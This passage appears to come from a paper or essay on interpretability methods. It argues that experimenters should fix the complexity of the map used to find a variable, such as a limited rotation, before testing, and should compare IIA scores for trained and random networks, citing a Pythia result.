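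The experimenter should also fix a limit on the map in advance, for instance "a rotation with at most 16 swapped dimensions at this site". If the variable appears only after someone relaxes the limit, the original claim has failed, and the larger map needs its own controls on new data. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that the same argument arose over probes, where people proposed plotting accuracy against complexity or penalising the length of a probe's description. Experimenters can take a similar practical approach here and plot IIA against the map's complexity for both the trained and the random network. In the largest Pythia model, IIA differed between the trained and random networks with a rotation but not with an eight-layer map, so only the rotation's score was evidence of something the model had learned.
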